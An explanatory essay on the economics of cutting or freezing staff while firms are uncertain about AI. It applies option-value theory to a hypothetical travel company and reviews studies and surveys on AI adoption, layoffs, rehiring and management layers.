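The Commonwealth Bank could have kept its 45 customer service staff for a few more months to see whether calls really fell. It would have paid some extra wages, but it might have avoided having to apologise. Economists have a theory of when such a delay is worthwhile.

A financial option gives its owner the right, but not the duty, to buy something later at an agreed price. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applies the same idea to investments that are hard to reverse, including hiring. A firm that puts off a costly step can still take it later, when it knows more. If it acts now, it gives up the value of keeping that choice open, which is called the option value.

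The value of waiting can be large. In simulations, *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) found that a firm may do best to delay investing until a project's benefits are twice its cost.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) set out a rule that a firm should commit only if delay costs more than the chance that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake. Possible good news is no reason to commit now, because a firm that waits can still go ahead if the news is good.

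### Fifty people the firm may not need

A hypothetical travel company employs 50 people to change customers' bookings. It doesn't know whether AI agents can do this work without them, but it will know in a year. Each person costs $100,000 a year, and produces $150,000 if the company needs them and nothing if it doesn't. Dismissing someone costs $40,000, and rehiring them or hiring a replacement costs $80,000. The dismissal cost is realistic for a generous employer, since the core of Block's February package, 20 weeks' pay plus $5,000, comes to about $43,000 on a $100,000 salary.

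The table shows the result per person over two years.

| Decision | If the company needs them | If it doesn't | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut now | −$70,000 | −$40,000 | −$55,000 |
| Wait a year | +$100,000 | −$140,000 | −$20,000 |

If the company dismisses the person now, it pays $40,000. If it later needs them, it pays $80,000 to rehire them and gains $50,000 in the second year ($150,000 − $100,000), for a total loss of $70,000. If it waits and does need them, it gains $50,000 in each year. If it waits and doesn't need them, it has paid $100,000 in wages for work it didn't need and still has to pay $40,000 to dismiss them.

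For all 50 people, the expected loss is $2.75 million if the company cuts now and $1 million if it waits. Rehiring costs more than it gains the company in a single year, so it makes sense only if the company expects to need the staff for longer. But later years don't change the comparison, because by then the company has the same staff whether it cut or waited.

Waiting isn't always better. Compared with waiting, cutting someone the company needs costs it $170,000: $40,000 for the dismissal, $50,000 in lost gains during the first year and $80,000 for rehiring. Keeping someone it doesn't need costs it only the year's wages, $100,000, since it pays for the dismissal either way. So cutting now is better if

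chance of not needing them × $100,000 > chance of needing them × $170,000

This is true when the company is more than 63% sure that it won't need them (170 ÷ 270).

A manager who looked only at this year's accounts would cut much sooner, once the company was 33% sure. At even odds, the average person produces $75,000 and costs $100,000, so keeping them seems to lose money. The higher threshold accounts for the cost of reversing a mistake and the chance to make a better-informed decision next year.

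The threshold rises with the cost of hiring. If hiring costs $20,000 instead of $80,000, perhaps because former staff would gladly come back, the threshold falls to 52%. If it costs $200,000, because new people take a long time to learn the company's systems, the threshold rises to 74%.

The threshold for cutting staff also depends on when the company will know the answer. If it will know in six months, it should cut now only if it is more than 74% sure. If it won't know for three years, the threshold drops to 47%, because waiting could mean paying three years of unnecessary wages. If it will never know, the threshold approaches the 33% of the simple test. Bernanke writes that uncertainty that won't shrink soon "does not affect the investment decision".

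The case for waiting is weaker if the best structure keeps changing. Reyes (2026) argues in *Uncertainty* that uncertainty about technology often builds up, because each advance can raise new questions instead of settling old ones. Still, the travel company only needs to know whether agents can change its bookings, and a year may be enough to find that out.

### Why hiring stops first

Suppose one of the 50 resigns. If the company fills the job and doesn't need it, it loses $220,000 on hiring, a year's wages and a dismissal. If it leaves the job empty for a year and does need it, it misses out on the $50,000 it would have gained from filling it. So it should fill the job now only if the chance of not needing it is below about 19% (50 ÷ 270).

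When the probability is between 19% and 63%, the company should neither hire nor dismiss. At 50%, for example, it keeps all its staff and leaves vacancies unfilled, even though it is as unsure about the filled jobs as the empty ones.

In *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks*, Bloom (2009) describes such a zone of inaction in a model of firms' hiring and investment. The zone widens when uncertainty rises. Even so, staff numbers fall because people keep leaving. Bloom assumes that 10% leave each year but notes that the actual American rate was 15% to 25%. The travel company could therefore lose between five and 12 of its 50 people in a year without dismissing anyone.

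The width of the zone depends on the cost of hiring and firing, and the invented figures of $40,000 and $80,000 are high. Bloom estimated from the accounts of American public companies between 1981 and 2000 that each hire or dismissal cost only 1.8% of annual wages. At $1,800 per person, the zone shrinks to between 33% and 35%, and there is hardly any reason to wait. Bloom also found a fixed cost of disruption of about 2.1% of annual sales, however many people a firm hires or dismisses at once, which would widen the zone again. A firm should therefore work out its own costs before it uses option value to justify a freeze.

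A firm may also be sure that it needs people but not know which kind. Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, said in Axios' *How the San Francisco Fed is seeing AI reshape hiring* (2026) that businesses worried more about hiring the "wrong workers" than about hiring too many. In a similar example from Bernanke's paper, oil exporters have formed a cartel, and investors can buy machines that use a lot of energy or machines that save it. Either seems better than holding on to their money, but they may still wait until they know whether the cartel will last. A firm that can't tell whether it will want specialists or generalists has the same reason to leave a job empty.

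However, a hiring freeze doesn't prove that a firm is waiting. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that large firms hired fewer technical staff after adopting an AI coding assistant but didn't lose or dismiss more of them. The economists think these firms wanted fewer junior programmers, although the pattern also resembles the zone of inaction. Reyes is also sceptical that delay is the main effect. When uncertainty about AI rose unexpectedly, as measured from newspaper articles up to April 2025, American wages and working hours fell while employment barely moved.

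Freezes also shift the harm from employees to applicants. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulated an economy that began with 250 positions. AI workers that cost 70% of a human wage eliminated about 12 human jobs. When the researchers made dismissal too expensive to use, five human jobs still disappeared because AI workers filled some of the openings.

### Reasons to act before the year is over

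At even odds, waiting leaves the travel company $1.75 million better off than acting early, so acting early is worthwhile only if it brings other gains of more than that amount.

Acting early may give the company knowledge that it can't get by waiting. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, separates uncertainty about outside prices from uncertainty about how much time, effort and material a project will take. The second kind disappears only as the work goes ahead. The travel company can wait to see what next year's AI models cost, but it may not discover that its booking staff also know which hotels lose reservations until it tries to run without them. That is a good reason to reorganise something early, though not necessarily to dismiss all 50.

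Investors may reward an early cut, as they seem to have done at Block. A higher share price helps a firm that needs to raise money or pays its staff in shares, but the price could fall again if the firm has to rehire. Executives may also feel unable to wait twelve months if they expect investors to judge them after six. A commentary in Fortune (2026) reports that 53% of investors expected AI to pay for itself within six months, whereas 84% of chief executives thought it would take years.

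Rivals are a stronger reason not to wait in some markets. If a competitor learns to change bookings instantly, the travel company could lose customers who won't return when it catches up. In a business where customers rarely switch, a year's delay may lose very few of them. The company could estimate its risk from how many customers it lost the last time a rival improved its service.

Some of the best staff may also leave while the company decides. The calculation above assumes that all 50 are still there in a year and work as well as before, so it makes waiting look slightly better than it is.

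### When firms copy each other

Firms may also make similar cuts by copying each other, without calculating anything. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organisations in the same field become so alike. Talking About Organizations' *Institutional Isomorphism*, a podcast's guide to their article, lists imitation as one of their three answers. When managers don't know what to do, copying others is an easy way to reduce the risk and keeps their organisation from standing out in the wrong way.

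On this account, ten firms that remove a layer in the same year may provide only one piece of evidence that removing layers works, or none if the first firm was guessing. Coinbase may have been imitating Block.

The pattern of staff cuts could help show whether firms are working out their own costs or copying each other. If they are working out their own costs, those with hard-to-replace staff should cut later and less than others. If they are copying, they should make similar cuts soon after a well-known company announces its own, even when their work is quite different. Neither pattern would be conclusive, because better AI models reach all firms at about the same time and could also cause a cluster of cuts.

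Competition can also produce similar cuts without imitation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a market in which a firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings, but those workers then spend less, and the lost sales are spread across every firm. With ten equal firms, each bears only a tenth of the loss it causes, so each automates more than would be best for all ten, including their owners, whatever the others do. The model leaves out uncertainty, so it can't be used to decide whether a firm should act this year or next.

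Weak sales are a more ordinary explanation. In a survey of managers, *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found that 41.9% of firms with a sustained fall in revenue expected AI to reduce their entry-level hiring, compared with 28.5% of other firms. Some of the firms with falling revenue may have needed to save money regardless of AI.

### Trying the change in one unit

The travel company could run a pilot instead of cutting all 50 jobs or doing nothing. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can introduce AI fully, run a pilot or wait. In the model, the pilot beats waiting only if its lessons are worth more than it costs and are still useful when the firm makes its later decision. Learning which bookings need human judgement would probably still help with next year's AI, but learning the quirks of this year's model might not.

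The model also shows why faster progress in AI can be a reason to delay full adoption, since a firm that commits now may be stuck with a system that can't use later improvements. In one of Tewari's illustrations, full adoption loses money if the system captures 20% of later progress, so a pilot is better. If it captures 80%, full adoption is worth about three times as much as the pilot. Tewari invests in AI companies, and the paper contains no data from real firms. The model is about AI systems, but the same reasoning suggests a firm can reorganise sooner if it picks a structure it can easily change.

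Suppose the 50 booking staff work in five offices of ten. The company moves one office's staff to other projects for six months and lets agents handle that office's bookings. If it turns out to need those staff, it loses half a year of their output, worth $750,000, so the expected cost at even odds is $375,000. But the company also learns six months earlier whether it needs booking staff. If it doesn't, it saves half a year's wages for all 50, which is $2.5 million, or $1.25 million at even odds. The trial is therefore worth running even if the other projects produce nothing, provided the result is reliable. A trial in all five offices would have an expected cost of about $1.9 million, which is more than the expected saving.

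The company could compare the trial office with the other four on how long a change takes, how many bookings go wrong, how often customers complain and how many problems reach the office manager. But with only one trial office, it couldn't easily separate the effect of the change from that of a good manager or a quiet season. It would do better to make the change in one office at a time, in random order, and compare the offices that have changed with those that haven't yet. Raymond and Dillon used a similar comparison across 5,414 firms, which could conveniently buy the coding assistant at their scheduled contract reviews, and these fell at different times.

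A trial in one office could still mislead the company about a firm-wide change. Staff there can ring experienced colleagues in the other four offices, who would be gone if the company cut all 50 jobs. The ten people also still have jobs, so the trial wouldn't show how many others would resign after real dismissals. Nor would it show whether the company can do without its regional managers, because they would still have four ordinary offices to run. A firm-wide change would show these problems, but would leave no unchanged offices for comparison and be much harder to reverse.

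Tewari also recommends deciding in advance which results would make the firm go ahead and which would make it stop. The travel company might agree to extend the change only if errors in the trial office stay within 5% of those elsewhere and its manager isn't working longer hours. Without such a rule, managers who like the new arrangement can prolong the trial until the numbers look good.

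## What employers have done about hiring and layoffs

While the travel company was unsure about its booking staff, its best choice was to keep them and leave vacancies empty. If many employers are in the same position, layoffs should be rare and hiring slow. According to official figures in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026), American employers laid off or discharged about 1% of their workers in October 2026, close to a historic low. The hiring rate was 3.4%, the same as in September. So if AI is changing employment, the change is more likely to appear in whom firms hire than in whom they dismiss.

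National totals for hiring and layoffs combine firms that depend on AI with firms that have never bought any. Payment and staff records from individual firms can separate the two groups.

### Firms that spend heavily on AI have grown

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) matched payments to AI vendors with staff records at 21,559 American firms from January 2021 to February 2026. The payments went through Ramp, which sells company cards and spending-management software and employs two of the three economists. The third works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the staff records for both this study and the one on AI-native start-ups.

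The economists counted a firm as an AI adopter once it had paid AI vendors at least $100 a month for three months in a row. They ranked adopters by spending per employee in those months, and treated the top third as heavy spenders and the rest as light ones.

The economists compared early adopters of AI with later ones, because a comparison with firms that never bought it would be misleading. The typical heavy spender was already growing by 8.9% a year before it adopted AI, while the typical firm that never adopted was growing by 1.6%. Suppose one design firm starts paying for AI in January 2023 and a similar one in January 2025. Until the second firm adopts, its growth gives some idea of how the first would have grown without AI. The economists compared heavy spenders only with future heavy spenders, and light spenders only with future light ones, and allowed for differences between sectors.

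The table shows average changes over the first two years after adoption.

| | Heavy spenders | Light spenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average staff before adopting | 27 | 193 |
| AI spending per employee per month | $33.67 | $2.78 |
| Change in total staff | +10.2% | −0.6% (could be chance) |
| Change in entry-level staff | +12.0% | −1.7% (could be chance) |

For the average heavy spender, 10.2% is fewer than three extra people. The gap widened from about 2% after three months to 21% after a year and 32% after 18 months. Kharazian and colleagues think firms needed time to learn how to use AI. But the records end in February 2026, so the 18-month figure covers only firms that had adopted AI by August 2024, and these may have been unusual.

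The comparison with later adopters doesn't explain why a firm bought AI when it did. A start-up that has just raised $10 million may buy AI subscriptions and hire ten people in the same few months, and the study would count the hiring as growth that followed AI. This is plausible because 34% of adopters had venture capital funding, compared with 9.5% of firms that never adopted.

There is some sign of such a problem. The economists checked 11 of the months before adoption, and in three of them the heavy spenders' staff numbers were already following a different trend from those of later adopters. Firms in the information sector, which includes many software, internet and media companies, passed this check in every month. Heavy spenders there grew by 13.4%, which makes them the best evidence in the study, though the margin of error means the figure could be anywhere from about 1% to 27%. No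 other sector showed a clear gain.

The study also leaves out any month in which a firm had fewer than five employees or spent less than $5,000 through Ramp. A start-up that bet everything on AI and collapsed would drop out of the data, so its failure would not count as evidence against AI.

Kharazian and colleagues advise young people to choose an employer that uses AI over a similar one that doesn't. This may be good advice even if AI didn't cause the growth, since a growing firm is a good place to look for a job.

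These results don't contradict the finding that AI-native start-ups have 25% fewer staff than comparable start-ups, because a firm can be smaller than its peers and still be growing faster.

### Freelancers are easier to drop

Firms that hire more employees may still be replacing other workers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), an earlier study of Ramp's records, looked at firms that had hired freelancers through websites such as Upwork and Fiverr before ChatGPT came out. More than half of the firms that used these websites in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later. Across the whole dataset, the websites' share of spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%.

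Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, each $1 fall in freelance spending came with only $0.03 of extra spending on AI. In the next most reliant group, it came with $0.30. Stevens thinks the true figure is probably between the two.

This is a saving only if AI now does the freelancers' work. A firm might instead have finished the project it needed them for, or given the best ones permanent jobs. Stevens also identified the most exposed firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers in one quarter of 2022. Some were probably unusually busy that quarter and would have spent less on freelancers later anyway. The figures also omit spending on AI from Google and Microsoft, and the wages of any engineers who set up the tools.

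The study gives good evidence that some firms changed whom they pay, but very little evidence about how firms are structured. Freelancers are usually outside the reporting hierarchy, so a firm can stop using them and keep the same teams, managers and layers. A firm also owes them no redundancy pay and can usually find others within days, so one that is unsure about AI gives up very little by trying to do without them.

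### White-collar jobs that nobody filled

The national figures for office work look worse than Ramp's. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by two research and policy groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimates that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" and that employers never hired them.

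The estimated gap of 1.5 million jobs depends on how fast white-collar employment would otherwise have grown. If growth since 2019 had slowed by about 0.7 percentage points a year for reasons unrelated to AI, that would account for the whole gap. It is more certain that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed.

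They also found that the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average in industries where AI use is widespread, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. The drop in those industries is more direct evidence of AI's effect than the national total, though they may also have hired the most during the pandemic.

RAISE US has an interest in the subject. It started with more than $500 million to educate and train workers affected by AI, Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation.

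The most recent data are more encouraging. Irwin reports that job openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, two areas that seem especially vulnerable to AI. But these figures cover only one month of openings, and the overall hiring rate didn't change.

White-collar employment can fall even while heavy AI spenders grow, because those firms employ so few people. The 1,664 heavy spenders in the Ramp study had about 44,000 staff, less than 2% of everyone in the sample. A 10.2% rise in headcount adds roughly 4,500 people. The light spenders had about 768,000 staff, so a 0.6% fall, the study's central estimate for them, would remove about 4,600 jobs and cancel the gain.

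This calculation is rough, because the estimates describe the average firm, not the average employee, and the light spenders' true change could be anything from a fall of about 3.7% to a rise of 2.6%. But it shows that the study's results don't rule out a loss of jobs among AI adopters as a whole, even though Kharazian and colleagues say they count against predictions of broad job loss.

Heavy spenders may also grow at other firms' expense. If a design firm uses AI to win a competitor's clients, it hires more people while the competitor stops replacing those who leave. The study would record the first firm's growth, but the competitor might lose more jobs than the first firm adds. Large firms affect the national total most, and Raymond and Dillon found that these firms hired fewer technical staff after adopting an AI coding assistant.

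### The reasons employers give

Between January and October 2026, employers announced 121,401 job cuts that they attributed to AI, compared with 54,836 in all of 2025. Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, takes these figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs.

The cuts attributed to AI come to about 12,000 a month. The United States has roughly 160 million jobs, so a monthly layoff rate of 1% means about 1.6 million layoffs and discharges, and the AI cuts are less than 1% of those. However, Challenger counts announcements, and most employers that let somebody go never announce a reason.

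Executives may blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause because it makes a cut look like progress, and investors seemed to like Dorsey's explanation at Block. The Work Forward's newsletter post *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* quotes a remark that AI is also politically safer to blame than President Trump's tariffs.

Some firms cut jobs to pay for AI, as Bussewitz notes. These cuts result from AI, but they aren't evidence that AI can do the work of the people who left.

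An employer's stated reason for layoffs can also be too vague to check. *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?*, an article by the research firm Forrester about AI as an excuse for layoffs, reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise already uses AI agents that displace workers in its finance department. Its finance chief said the company was cutting 2,500 jobs, 5% of its workforce, to become "leaner, faster, and more competitive". Any company could give that reason in any year, so it doesn't show how many of the 2,500 jobs the agents replaced.

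Employers can also leave AI out of their stated reasons for layoffs when it played a part, as Block may have done in November. So the Challenger count could be too high or too low.

Asking executives whether their firms use AI doesn't show whether AI caused job cuts either. Kharazian and colleagues cite a survey by Yotzov and co-authors in which about 69% of firms in four countries said they actively used AI, and a related American estimate of about 78%. When most firms use AI, most firms that cut jobs will also use it, whatever their reason for cutting.

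### Cuts made before the AI worked

Many executives say openly that they acted on what they expect AI to do. Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* summarises a global report by Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan. They found that, in anticipation of AI, 90% of organisations had reduced or frozen hiring and 60% had reduced headcount. They reported thirty times as many of these anticipatory cuts, including planned ones, as cuts that followed from AI already in use, which implies that only about 2% of organisations had made the latter.

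This is more relevant to structure than most surveys of layoffs. A firm that cuts staff before the AI works can't have tested whether the remaining staff and the AI can run the business together, so it is guessing about both the AI and the structure, though it may guess right. The figures don't show what share of staff these organisations cut, and a firm that left one job empty may count the same as one that dismissed thousands.

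Strada Institute for the Future of Work's *Entry-Level Hiring in the AI Era*, a survey of nearly 1,500 American executives and senior talent leaders, found almost the opposite about hiring. According to Kentucky Chamber's *New Report Examines How AI Is Reshaping Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), 46% of employers that had at least explored AI increased their entry-level hiring in 2025, and only 13% reduced it.

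The surveys used different questions, which explains some of the contrast. A firm could freeze hiring in its call centre because of AI and still recruit more graduates overall. Strada's figures also count employers, not jobs, so a shop that hired two trainees instead of one offsets a bank that hired 500 fewer. But 90% and 13% are so far apart that at least one of the surveys probably reached an unusual group of firms. The Burning Glass and RAISE US figures come from jobs and advertisements, so they are a better guide to how many positions exist.

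Chief executives also report waiting. The Work Forward cites a Wall Street Journal report from December that two thirds of them were freezing hiring because of "looming uncertainty" about the economy and AI. This resembles the zone of inaction but isn't clear evidence of it, because the answer combines two kinds of uncertainty and neither is specifically about structure. An executive who fears a recession would give the same answer as one who can't decide between specialists and generalists.

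Whether the cuts increase returns is unclear. *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes a study by the research firm Gartner, which found that 80% of the companies surveyed had reduced their workforce but found no correlation between cuts and a higher return on investment. This doesn't rule out a benefit, since struggling firms may cut more and earn less for other reasons.

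Layoffs could backfire through their effect on the staff who remain. In Fortune (2026), researchers who compared millions of employee reviews with company results argue that layoffs attributed to AI make employees feel worse about it. They found that those feelings were one of the strongest predictors of whether a firm that uses AI becomes more productive. Meta's staff survey would fit this argument, but the link may also arise because employees dislike AI most at firms that were already badly run.

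### Who regrets it, and who rehires

Several organisations have tried to measure how often employers reverse AI layoffs. Their figures range from 16% to well over half, mostly because they are percentages of different groups.

Human Resources Director reports on a Careerminds survey in which nearly a third of employers had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they cut, and another 35.6% had rehired for more than half. *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) covers Forrester's finding on regret. Hong describes surveys by the recruitment agency Robert Half and by SHL, which sells tests for job applicants and staff. *AI Rebounding* (2026), a blog post by SmarterArticles, details SHL's method and a forecast that Gartner publicised in September.

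| Organisation | What it sells | Who answered | Result | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careerminds | Help for dismissed staff | Employers | 35.6% rehired for more than half of the roles | Employers that had cut roles |
| Forrester | Research and advice | Employers | 55% regret the cuts | Employers that cut jobs for AI |
| Robert Half | Recruitment | US hiring managers | 32% brought back the same or similar roles | Managers whose organisations cut positions because of AI |
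| SHL | Tests for applicants and staff | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | 16% had lost a job to AI and been asked back | Everyone who answered |
| Gartner | Research and advice | Nobody (a forecast) | 30% will need to be rehired by 2029 | Employees laid off because AI replaced them |

Averaging these figures would be wrong because they measure different things. If 32% of employers bring back some roles, the share of roles that come back could be 3% or 30%. A firm can also regret layoffs without rehiring anyone. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) combines the two, reporting that in some studies roughly a third of companies had either rehired people or expressed regret.

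Most of these organisations would also benefit if employers believed the results. Robert Half earns money when firms recruit, and SHL earns money when they test people before deciding whom to keep. Gartner and Forrester sell advice to executives who are worried about getting AI wrong. The numbers may still be right, but no neutral body has produced a figure to check them against.

The reasons for rehiring are more informative than the totals. In the Robert Half survey, 40% of the managers whose organisations had brought roles back said the work needed knowledge of the organisation or context that AI couldn't replace. That is about 13% of all the managers whose organisations had cut positions for AI (0.40 × 0.32). Similarly, teams at Meta lost engineers who understood their systems. This is relevant to structure because a firm has to decide who holds such knowledge and who has access to it.

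But 39% mentioned growing demand, and managers could evidently give more than one reason. A firm that rehires because it has more customers may not have concluded that its AI or its new structure failed. A firm can also restore a role without restoring its old structure, as Klarna did with its on-demand pool of agents.

Forecasters disagree about what rehiring will cost. Gartner expects it to cost more than keeping people would have, and 51% of the people in SHL's survey who had been asked back wanted a substantial pay rise. Forrester expects employers to quietly refill about half of the jobs they cut, abroad or at lower wages.

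### Is it really one in five workers?

Press reports differ on what SHL's American figure of 19.1% measures. The headline of Hong's article refers to nearly 20% of "U.S. workers replaced by AI", which suggests that a fifth of those who lost their jobs were asked back. The article itself says that 19.1% of all American respondents had been replaced by AI and then asked to return. SmarterArticles describes the figure the same way and gives 13% for Britain. With 1,029 Americans and 1,007 Britons in the sample, the two figures average to the 16% SHL reports overall.

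So the figure refers to all workers, but it isn't believable as a national estimate. It would mean that about 30 million Americans had lost a job to AI and been invited back. Employers have attributed about 176,000 announced cuts to AI since the start of 2025. Even if they hid most of the cuts AI caused, the true number could hardly be more than a hundred times higher.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had YouGov ask 1,250 American workers in summer 2026 whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 3% said yes. SHL's share is six times as large, but it should be smaller, because workers can only be asked back to a job they have lost.

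Perhaps some of SHL's respondents counted being taken off a task as losing a job to AI, or answered the online form carelessly. Dixon's question included an example of what that loss meant, which probably helped. SHL also recorded invitations to return, and some people will have turned them down. The survey is more useful for what people would want before going back, though only about 330 of its respondents had been asked.

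### Are firms removing managers?

Almost all of this evidence is about how many people firms employ, and headcount can change while the layers stay the same.

In a 2025 workforce survey by Korn Ferry, which recruits executives and advises firms on how to organise, 41% of employees said their company had trimmed management layers. The figure reflects what employees had noticed, and the cuts may not be due to AI, since many firms cut managers to save money long before AI agents were practical.

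The Ramp study uses a less direct measure, the share of staff whose job titles put them at manager level or above. At firms that spent heavily on AI, this share fell by 1.5 percentage points after they adopted it. The number of managers rose by nearly 7%, but the number of other staff grew faster.

If managers made up a quarter of a firm's staff, a fall of 1.5 points would raise the number of other staff per manager from 3.0 to about 3.3. A firm could do this by assigning more juniors to each manager, without removing a layer of management or changing who decides what. The managers' share rose by 0.7 points at firms that spent little on AI, so buying some AI doesn't by itself seem to reduce it.

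Job titles don't show who reports to whom, and Kharazian and colleagues say they don't know which practices produced the growth at heavy spenders. They add that firms that have worked this out "have no incentive to share how they did it". If so, some of those 1,664 firms could already have a good structure without others learning how to copy it.
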